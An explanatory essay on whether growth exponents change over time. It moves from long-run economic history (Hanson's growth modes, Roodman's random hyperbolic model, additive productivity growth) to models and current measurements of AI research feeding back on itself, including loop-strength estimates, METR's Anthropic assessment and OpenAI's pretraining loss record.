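| Mode | Doubling time of output | When it became dominant | Doublings of output while it dominated |
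|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | at least 9.2 |

In the simplest version, output is a sum of sectors that each grow exponentially. Suppose 1% of an economy grows 10% a year and the rest grows 1%. At first the total grows 1.09% a year, so an observer would hardly notice the fast sector. After 51 years the two sectors are equal in size and the total grows 5.5% a year. After a century it grows 9.9%. The total accelerates even though p is one in both sectors throughout.

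Hanson's preferred version also lets neighbouring growth modes help or displace each other. Farming competed with hunting for land and labour, which made the transition to farming sharp. Industry and farming supported each other, so the transition to industry was gradual and, on this fit, reached its midpoint only in 2020.

Hanson suggests that the economy did not grow at the faster rate from the beginning because a new mode of growth may need an economy of a certain size, density or technical level. Alternatively, a larger economy may have more chances to discover a new mode. Under either explanation, the timing of a switch depends on the level the economy has already reached.

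The exponent, then, is one within a mode but much higher across modes. Over the two transitions together, the growth rate doubled about 15 times while output doubled 16.5 times, which corresponds to p of about 1.9, close to Kremer's figure for population. Researchers studying the same history could therefore report an exponent of 1 or 1.9, depending on whether they looked at a few centuries or a million years.

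Hanson's model fits the data with an average error of 1.7%, compared with 10% for the best simple hyperbola, the curve that the self-improvement equation produces when p is above one. But Hanson's model has eight adjustable parameters and the hyperbola has at most three, so we would expect it to fit more closely.

Hanson's model has done less well at forecasting. It implied that the world economy would be doubling about every 13 years around 2020, but the economy took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson also used past transitions to estimate the next one. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as hunting or farming, a new mode would have begun in 1976 or 1996. Its doubling time would have been between one and three weeks. These estimates rest on only two earlier modes, and Hanson presented them as projections from assumed regularities.

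### Roodman's random hyperbolic model

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, asked whether a single equation with random shocks could account for the whole record, including the periods that look like separate modes. Roughly, the growth rate of world output y in this model is

g = sy^B + δ + random shocks

where s is a constant and δ allows for depreciation. If B is zero, growth is exponential apart from the shocks. If B is positive, growth accelerates, and apart from depreciation the exponent p is 1 + B. The shocks feed into later growth, so a plague or an early invention can move all subsequent history forward or back.

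Using output since 10,000 BC, Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so p is about 1.55. Starting from the economy of 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output. Roodman does not expect output to literally become infinite, because the laws of physics forbid it and the model leaves out limits on natural resources. Adding a resource that production uses up turned a simulated explosion into a collapse.

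To test the model, Roodman refitted it at each date using only earlier data and compared its forecasts with what happened next. Output was higher than forecast during the first century of the industrial revolution and lower than forecast from 1960 on. A model with a single exponent and independent shocks therefore misses something, and the errors follow the pattern one would expect if the growth process had changed twice.

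The evidence for separate regimes is still modest. In a comment on the online essay *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, Roodman reports that a fit to data up to 1700 gave a probability of about 10% to output as high as that of 1820. He finds it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, but he knows of no simple theory, meaning a small set of differential equations, whose solutions have such episodes. He also notes that episodes do not rule out a singularity. If each of Hanson's later modes lasted eight doublings and ran 150 times faster than the one before, the next would last about four months and its successor less than a day, so infinitely many modes would fit into a finite time.

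Other participants in the same discussion disagreed about how distinct the episodes were. One saw a clear reason for a break at the start of farming, when people began to produce more food than they found, but thought the industrial revolution had too many competing explanations. Another thought growth within each era might have been irregular, with only a rough upper limit on its pace, in which case the exponential modes are a simplification of poor data.

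Roodman argues that the steady growth of the last two centuries is harder to explain than the acceleration before it. The steady growth could be a temporary departure from accelerating growth, or a stage on the way to slower growth.

### A reproduction number for AI research

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) applies the idea of a changing exponent to AI. Its model defines capability as x = ln A, where A is the factor by which efficiency on a fixed set of research tasks has improved. It then compares two effects of a small improvement.

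- Better AI makes later research more productive. Burtsev calls the strength of this effect the recursive gain, a. Only a fraction of it, χ, survives testing, training and deployment and reaches the next system.
- Further progress becomes harder, at a rate σ.

Their ratio is the reproduction number:

R = χa/σ

Suppose a 1% rise in efficiency could make research 0.8% more productive, but only half of this gain survives, and the same 1% rise makes further improvements 0.5% harder. R is then 0.4/0.5, or 0.8, and each improvement leads to a smaller one. If three quarters of the gain survives, R is 1.2 and each improvement leads to a larger one. Without delays, the exponent p equals 1 + χa − σ, which is 0.9 in the first case and 1.1 in the second, and R exceeds one exactly when p does.

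Larger budgets speed everything up but need not change R or p. Fast progress therefore doesn't prove that amplification is happening, and amplification can begin while progress is still unremarkable.

The delay τ between an improvement and its effect on later research makes the change harder to see. Near the threshold, a small extra gain in capability grows at a yearly rate of about

vσ(R − 1) / (1 + vσRτ)

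where v is the current growth rate of efficiency. The expression is zero at R = 1 and rises smoothly from there, so nothing sudden happens at the crossing. With R = 1.2, σ = 0.5, a delay of half a year and efficiency rising 2.7-fold a year (v = 1), an unexpected 1% gain would be worth about 1.08% a year later. Data on AI progress are far too noisy to reveal that.

When research is very fast, the delay limits growth, and the growth rate approaches (ln R)/τ. In the example, the 1% gain could grow to at most 1.44% after a year, because each half-year cycle multiplies it by no more than 1.2. Only a shorter cycle or a higher R would raise this limit.

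Amplification can also end. Burtsev supposes that a given approach to AI has a frontier, X, and that progress without feedback is proportional to (1 − x/X)^β, with β above zero. The difficulty then rises as

σ = β/(X − x)

which grows without limit as x approaches X. If the gain from feedback stays bounded, R must fall to zero near the frontier, however strong the amplification was before. A new architecture or training method could move the frontier outward and start another episode, so the result puts no final ceiling on AI.

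Burtsev illustrates this with simulations in which capability runs from 0 today to 1 at the frontier, with general intelligence at 0.5 and superintelligence at 0.8. The simulations set β to 2 and let χ rise from 0.5 towards 1 as AI improves.

| Recursive gain, a | Highest R reached | Years to 0.5 | Years to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 24 | 96 |
| 0.5 | 0.18 | 21 | 74 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 25 |
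| 6 | 2.1 | 8 | 11 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 5 |

No data determine the values of the gain, the surviving fraction or β, and Burtsev chose the baseline of 24 years to match expert surveys, so the dates are not forecasts. But the case with a gain of 3 shows how growth can be nearly exponential without an exponent of one. R starts at 0.75, rises above one when x is about 0.11 and falls back below one at 0.30. If we ignore the half-year delay, the growth rate of efficiency stays within 10% of its starting value until the halfway mark, whereas without feedback it would have fallen by three quarters by then.

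The balance in this case is approximate and tolerates some error. With a gain of 2, the growth rate at the halfway mark would be about 40% lower than at the start, and with a gain of 4 it would be about 40% higher.

The regime can also change when laboratories start or stop sharing results, even if the technology stays the same. Burtsev extends the model to several laboratories that learn from each other. If two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 alone and each gains 0.3 from the other's improvements, the pair has a reproduction number of 1.1. If they stopped sharing results, each would drop back to 0.8.

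### Growth spurts

In Burtsev's model all of research gets harder together. Cunningham and colleagues consider what happens when AI speeds up only one part of it. They call the result a growth spurt. In their example, an AI system depends on two processes, and the computing costs of the two add up:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

Here A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. AI helps improve A₂, while A₁ stays fixed. A can never exceed A₁, however high A₂ rises.

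To see how the spurt ends, suppose the process that AI can improve initially uses 90% of the computing, so that a 1% rise in its efficiency raises overall efficiency by 0.9%. Suppose also that the process's past progress has a spillover exponent of 0.5, and that a 1% rise in overall efficiency makes AI more capable, which speeds up the process's progress by 0.8%. The table starts from overall growth of 100% a year.

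| Improvement in A₂ | Improvement in A | Share of computing used by the improving process | Growth rate of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 90% | 100% |
| 1.8-fold | 1.7-fold | 83% | 104% |
| 10-fold | 5.3-fold | 47% | 63% |
| 100-fold | 9.2-fold | 8% | 5% |

At first growth accelerates. But as the improving process gets cheaper, it accounts for less of the total cost, so further gains in it matter less. Overall growth peaks after only a 1.7-fold improvement. The process keeps accelerating until it is about five times as efficient as at the start, so engineers who tracked only that process would think overall growth was still accelerating.

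Cunningham and colleagues add that some components have little room to improve. If software already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, it can improve only twofold. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures, where checking takes more. A spurt could resume if AI later learned to improve the component that had become the bottleneck. Progress might then come in a series of spurts whose average could look steadier than any one of them.

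### From human speed to machine speed

Ord describes a sequence in which growth is exponential twice, at very different rates. At first people do the research, and AI capability doubles at a pace set by human work. As AI takes over more of the research, each cycle of the feedback loop gets shorter and the growth rate climbs. Once the cycles reach their minimum length, growth can be exponential again, now at the much faster pace set by machines. Finally, capability levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

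To illustrate how different the stages are, suppose every cycle improves the system by 10% and the first takes a year. Each later cycle is 10% shorter than the last until cycles take a week.

Cycles shorten to the one-week minimum after 38 cycles and just under ten years, by which time the system has improved 37-fold. Until then, the growth rate rises as if p were about 2.1, and without the minimum there would be a singularity at year ten. Once cycles take a week, p is one and the system improves 142-fold every year. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, this stage lasts only about two years before growth slows.

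An observer in the second exponential stage would have two years of very steady data and could easily conclude that steady growth was normal for self-improving AI. An observer in the first stage could make the same mistake. Ord presents the sequence as one plausible scenario.

### What a changing exponent can explain

The best-known record of steady growth covers less improvement than its length suggests. According to Roodman, income per person in the United States has grown by an average of 1.7% a year since 1820, which makes it about 29 times as high two centuries later. Any constant p between 0.8 and 1.2 would keep the growth rate within a factor of two over such a rise. AI algorithms have recently become 2.5 times as efficient each year, a rate that produces a 29-fold gain in less than four years. Two centuries of steady American growth are therefore weak evidence about whether AI progress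 could remain steady for a decade.

A slow crossing can explain a period like this without any exact condition, but other steady stages need one. Hanson assumes that growth within each mode is exponential, and Ord's machine-speed stage requires equal percentage gains from every cycle. Roodman finds that steady growth essentially never occurs when all inputs to production depend on output, as Growiec's 2007 theorem implies. Dividing history into stages shortens the time for which an exact condition has to hold approximately, but the exponential growth within each stage still has to be explained.

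A theory that allows the exponent to change at any time can also fit any history, because any speed-up can be attributed to a new mode and any slowdown to a bottleneck. In the discussion of economic history, one participant argued in statistical terms that a model with three exponentials has more free parameters, so any particular version of it deserves a lower probability before one looks at the data.

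The accounts above avoid this problem to different degrees. In Kremer's, the switch happens because income rises enough to reduce fertility, and researchers can check this in countries that became rich at different times. Hanson's minimum scale would be equally informative if anyone knew it for the next mode, but so far it has been estimated only by averaging the earlier ones. Burtsev's formula shows which quantities to measure, but nobody has yet estimated them separately.

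The example of growth spurts gives the most definite prediction, because an AI company could know in advance what share of its computing goes to processes that AI cannot improve. If that share is a tenth, a spurt can raise overall efficiency at most tenfold, and if it is half, a spurt can at most double efficiency.

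## What measurements say about the exponent

The models so far treat steady exponential growth as a fact that a theory must explain. American income per person appears to have grown roughly exponentially since 1820. But productivity is closer to what A stands for in the models, and economists disagree about the shape of its growth.

### Was growth exponential at all?

Total factor productivity is the part of output that extra machines and hours of work cannot account for. Philippon (2022), in *Additive Growth*, argues that it rises by a constant amount each year, so its percentage growth rate keeps falling. If American productivity in 1947 is set to 1, it has gained about 0.0245 a year since. That gain was 2.45% of productivity in 1947 but only about 1.2% in 1987, when productivity had doubled.

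Philippon tests whether productivity grows linearly or exponentially by imagining two forecasters in 1983 who know only the data since 1947. One fits a straight line (the additive model) and the other an exponential, and both predict productivity up to 2019. The straight line does much better. If productivity starts at 1 and rises by 0.0245 a year, it reaches 1.88 after 36 years and 2.76 after 72, whereas an exponential that matches the first 36 years would predict 3.54. Both curves fit the years before 1983 about equally well, so Philippon concludes that one has to compare their forecasts, and that telling them apart takes at least ten years of new data. For 23 countries since 1890, the exponential model's ten-year forecasts had errors 30% to 60% larger than the additive model's.

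Productivity that grows in constant steps has an exponent of zero, but the exponent for output per hour is higher. Better technology also leads firms to install more machines, so in Philippon's model output per hour eventually rises as productivity to the power 1.43, which gives it a growth exponent of 0.3. Output per hour therefore looks closer to exponential than productivity does, though both exponents are far below one, the value for exponential growth.

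There are reasons to discount some of this evidence. Over longer periods, Philippon has to let the size of the steps change, around 1930 in the United States and in the late 1600s and around 1830 in Britain. A line with one such break has four adjustable numbers, while a simple exponential has two. Countries that are catching up with richer ones also tend to slow down as they get closer, whatever happens at the technological frontier. Part of the additive model's advantage comes from the fluctuations around the trend rather than the trend itself. American growth rates fluctuated much more before the Second World War than after it, while the fluctuations in yearly steps stayed about the same size. None of these objections explains the forecast from 1983, which concerns the leading economy and needs no break.

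The long record still shows acceleration because the steps became larger after each break. Philippon's account therefore resembles Hanson's sequence of growth modes, except that growth within each period is linear.

### More researchers for the same growth

The shape of the productivity curve does not reveal the spillover exponent φ, because research effort was growing too. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb therefore divided the growth rate of an output in each field, such as the density of computer chips or the yield of a crop, by the number of researchers working to improve it. In Romer's model this ratio is constant. Studying single fields also answers economists who say that extra researchers merely spread out over extra products.

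Chip density doubled about every two years for decades, but keeping that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Across the American economy, productivity growth per researcher has fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s.

The chip figures imply that φ is below one. In the idea production function, A grows at the rate δL^λ A^(φ−1). If that rate stays constant while the number of researchers L multiplies, A^(φ−1) must shrink, and since A is rising, that requires φ < 1. The number of researchers rose 18-fold over about four decades, or roughly 7% a year, while A doubled every two years, or about 35% a year. Dividing the second rate by the first gives returns to research of about 5, so φ is 0.8 if λ is one and 0.9 if λ is a half. The exponent for chips is therefore much closer to Romer's value of one than the exponent for the whole economy, where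 the returns are about 0.31.

These numbers depend on matching researchers to results. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) recounts that Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the price of light but gave up because electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all affected it. Researchers in one field also benefit from discoveries in others, and counting only that field's researchers leaves out this contribution.

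Philippon points out that Alexey Guzey and colleagues (2021) found the conclusion sensitive to the choice of productivity measure. But additive growth would imply that φ is negative rather than one, because the amount added to productivity each year, L^λ A^φ, would stay constant while the number of researchers L and productivity A both rose.

### Returns to research in software

The usual way to estimate the returns to AI research, λ/(1 − φ), is to divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. This rearranges Jones's formula for steady growth. The returns must exceed one for fully automated research on fixed hardware to accelerate.

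The formula holds only on a balanced growth path, where the growth rate of efficiency is constant. Suppose λ and φ are both 0.5, so the true returns are 1, and research effort triples every year. On the balanced path, efficiency would also triple every year, a continuous growth rate of 110%. But if effort used to grow more slowly, efficiency may still be growing at only 70%, with its growth rate rising. Dividing the two rates would give returns of 0.64, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the loop was too weak to sustain exponential growth. If efficiency growth were instead still slowing towards its steady rate, the same calculation would overestimate the returns.

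This problem is smaller for AI than for national economies. With the same λ, half of the gap between 1/g and its final value closes in about 15 months when effort triples every year, compared with about 70 years in an economy whose research workforce grows 2% a year. Cunningham and colleagues consider the balanced path a reasonable approximation for the recent past, but do not expect it to hold once self-improvement takes effect.

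Erdil and colleagues applied several statistical methods to older kinds of software. For Stockfish, an open-source chess program, they estimated returns of about 0.83 from its progress between 2013 and 2024. Much of that progress came in a single jump in 2020, when the program adopted neural networks. It is also unclear whether to count only the people working on leading chess programs or everyone working on game-playing software, and in a young field the smaller group may grow far faster. Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of effort explained progress significantly better than assuming effort had no effect.

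*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes 1.25 from the same work as a typical value for the returns in software. With its assumed λ of 0.4, this makes φ equal to 0.68, so p under full automation would be 1.08. The model also allows for about a factor of ten of uncertainty in 1 − φ. If 1 − φ ranges from 0.1 to 1, the returns fall from 4 to 0.4 and p falls from 1.3 to 0.4, a range that includes both a rapid explosion and a marked slowdown.

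Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's 2025 report on a software intelligence explosion, also studied the history of software progress. Cunningham and colleagues summarise both investigations as finding that past software progress does not speed up future progress enough to cause acceleration by itself. In other words, φ is below one, and any acceleration would have to come from AI doing more of the research.

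Past growth is weak evidence about what would happen if AI labour grew alone, because the main inputs to AI research have grown together. Staff at leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, and the total supply of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year. Whitfill and Wu tried to separate the effects of labour and computing power using changes in their relative prices. Their baseline model implies that one can easily replace the other. When they allow for the growing size of experiments, the estimated elasticity of substitution falls to about zero, so extra researchers without extra chips would add almost nothing. Both estimates come from limited data on wages and research computing, so they do not settle how far the measured returns to research would apply to AI researchers working on fixed hardware.

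### How strong is the loop now?

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues roughly calculated the loop's current strength. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many AI tests on one scale. Epoch AI, the research group that publishes the index, scores GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150 and GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025) at 155.

The calculation multiplies three numbers. The first is the returns to research, which come out at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year in the period used. The measure of effort weights the growth of staff, experimental computing and AI labour by each one's share of research spending. Nobody outside the companies knows these shares, but they hardly matter if all three inputs triple.

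The second number is the effect of better algorithms on capability. Existing models score about 6.5 index points higher for each 2.7-fold increase in training computation. Cunningham and colleagues assume that an algorithm 2.7 times as efficient would have the same effect.

The third number, the extra research effort that one index point brings, is the least certain. The product exceeds one if this number is above 1/6.5, or about 15%. At that value, better algorithms that raise efficiency 2.7-fold add 6.5 points. Those points raise research effort 2.7-fold, which eventually raises efficiency by another 2.7-fold, so growth neither speeds up nor slows down. To reach this threshold, research effort would have to double about every five index points, the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 Pro.

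One estimate of the loop strength compares two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is a doubling every eight points, or about 9% per point. Multiplying by 6.5 gives a loop strength of about 0.56. A 2.7-fold gain in efficiency would then lead to a further gain of only about 1.8-fold.

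The total feedback exponent p is closer to one than the loop strength, because past discoveries also affect new ones directly. With φ = 0.5, p would be 0.78, and with φ = 0.8, it would be 0.91. If outside inputs stopped growing, progress would slow in both cases, but much more gradually with φ = 0.8.

### How much the calculation can bear

The fourfold figure comes from engineers' own impressions, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4- to twofold, and a twofold gain would halve the loop strength to 0.28. The fourfold figure also describes engineers' tasks, while much research spending goes on computing. By one estimate, researchers' salaries make up about a third of the cost of training a model. If AI made researchers four times as productive and left everything else unchanged, research effort would rise by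 about 59%, and the loop strength would be only 0.19.

An average over 16 points can also hide a rising trend. If AI made researchers 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and the next six raised that to four times, the loop strength would have been 0.26 over the first ten and 1.06 over the last six, slightly above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the true loop strength to be rising, since the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They therefore do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

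Estimates of algorithmic progress differ even more. Hans Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found that efficiency in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, improved 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for the largest. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated a threefold yearly improvement for pretraining, the value used in the calculation. For all stages of training together, Parker Whitfill and colleagues (2025) estimated 3.5-fold, and Ho (2026) estimated tenfold. The table uses the calculation's other assumptions, including research effort that triples every year and the fourfold gain in productivity.

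| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Returns to research | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 1.18 |

The highest estimate would reverse the conclusion, unless research effort has also grown faster than the calculation assumes, which it may well have. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. If effort also grew tenfold a year, the returns would again be 1.

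The figure of 6.5 points also has a weakness. Gundlach's results suggest that many improvements in algorithms help mainly in larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms raise capability only until their efficiency matches the amount of training computation. On fixed hardware, capability would then stop rising even if the algorithms kept improving. They add that companies may have found such algorithms because they kept building larger models, and that researchers limited to fixed hardware might look for other kinds of improvements.

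Spending gives another estimate of the third number. If companies divide their research budgets efficiently, the effect of AI labour on research effort equals AI labour's share of the budget. An older comparison of larger models with longer running times suggests that one more index point is equivalent to 15% to 30% more AI labour. At the upper figure, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the threshold. At the lower figure, even the entire budget would not quite be enough. Nobody has published the actual share, but Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low compared with the shares for staff and experiments.

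METR researchers found similar evidence when they paid for AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. People kept finding improvements, at a cost of about $2,500 for each further 1%. Extra AI labour therefore soon had diminishing returns on this task, though a single small model may be a poor guide to research at a leading company.

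### The speed-up at Anthropic

Newer evidence suggests that the loop has strengthened. METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, examining internal test results, computing use and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, though Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the data give values from 1.1 to 2.9. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. METR is confident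 that faster growth in training computation does not explain it.

The index is roughly a logarithm of capability, so if its slope doubles, the growth rate has doubled. An exponent above one would produce this increase, but an exponent below one can too. In Jones's model, a sudden increase in the number of researchers temporarily raises the growth rate. The same could happen when companies start using coding agents.

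Davidson (2026) reports in *Updates from METR report* that research labour seems to have grown much more per index point than he had expected. This is the least certain number in the earlier calculation. Progress also doubled in speed without faster growth in training computation, which counts against the most extreme claim about computing bottlenecks but does not test the milder claim that chips will limit progress at several times today's pace. Davidson now considers accelerating progress more likely, but thinks it "could still go either way".

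A rival explanation needs no feedback. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a collection of posts that includes recent comments on METR's findings, nostalgebraist (2024) observes that OpenAI's scores also began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused the speedup. It came with reasoning models, which companies train to work through problems at length by rewarding successful answers (reinforcement learning). Anthropic may have gained the same benefit a year later. On this account, each company had one jump from a new training method, and growth was steady before and after it.

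Epoch AI also finds that progress accelerated on three of four measures when reasoning models arrived. On the fourth, a set of unusual programming problems that allow only five attempts and no outside tools, a single straight line fits best. Epoch suggests that recent reinforcement learning has not targeted these conditions. The faster rise on the other measures could therefore partly reflect what companies chose to train for.

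### OpenAI's pretraining record

Another series comes from pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. The model's loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of this loss in November, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed it for METR. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

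The break is even sharper in terms of efficiency. Effective computation counts both larger training runs and better algorithms. In the usual scaling laws, each doubling of it removes the same fraction of the loss that remains above a fixed minimum, so steady exponential growth in effective computation should lower the loss more and more slowly. If those laws still hold, the growth rate of effective computation must have risen more than sevenfold.

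But the ratio of seven also reflects how slow the earlier period was. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that the record shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Most of OpenAI's progress in between came from later stages of training. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed for about two years to make larger pretraining runs work, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research, using computing power it already had. OpenAI's Greg Brockman similarly described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. A delayed burst of this kind would produce a sharp break even if AI had contributed nothing to the research.

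The timing fits this explanation well, but it also fits feedback from coding agents, which improved over the same months. The published losses are not enough to separate the two explanations, because they come without figures for the computing power, staff and AI labour behind each model. The sample of code is also small, and between GPT-4 and GPT-4o OpenAI changed how it divides text into units, which can affect the scores. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, but Mowshowitz doubts this.

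Loss is also an incomplete measure of capability. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which adds Anthropic's own loss curve, explains that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. General capability indices also show no break to match the one in OpenAI's loss. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026) reports a hypothesis from METR researchers to explain this gap, which is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. A sevenfold change in the pace of one measure therefore does not mean that AI capability as a whole is growing seven times as fast.

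### Separating feedback from inputs

No finite set of data could show that the exponent p is exactly one. If p were 1.001, the growth rate would double only after technology had improved by a factor of about 10^301, so no record could distinguish that value from one. Data can still rule out an exponent of one, for example by showing that p lies between 0.6 and 0.8. They can also show that growth will stay nearly steady over the next thousandfold improvement, which is more useful for a forecast than the exact value of p.

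For AI, the larger difficulty is that progress and research effort have risen together. Suppose a company's algorithms become five times as efficient in a year, while their growth rate doubles. If research effort stayed constant, p must be about 1.43. But the same figures also fit a 20-fold rise in effort with λ and φ both equal to 0.5. If investors paid for all of that rise, p is only 0.5, and growth will slow once the money stops increasing. If better AI produced all of it, effort rose almost as the square of efficiency, and p is again about 1.43.

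An outsider therefore needs to know how much effort grew and what caused the growth. Cunningham and colleagues ask AI companies to publish what they spend on staff, experiments, data and running AI researchers, and how much computation their models have needed since 2024. They also want efficiency measured at several model sizes, to show how much of the progress would remain if training runs stopped growing.

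Experiments could address the cause more directly. A company could randomly assign research teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress. This would be expensive, so Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying AI labour instead, or asking managers how much faster they would advance with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Another proposal is a randomised trial of the effect of extra capability, which could be run by giving some teams the newest model and others an older one. With models one index point apart, the threshold corresponds to a difference in research effort of only 15%, which ordinary variation between teams could easily hide. With models five points apart, it corresponds to a twofold difference. The company would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models, because the effect of an extra point is likely to change.
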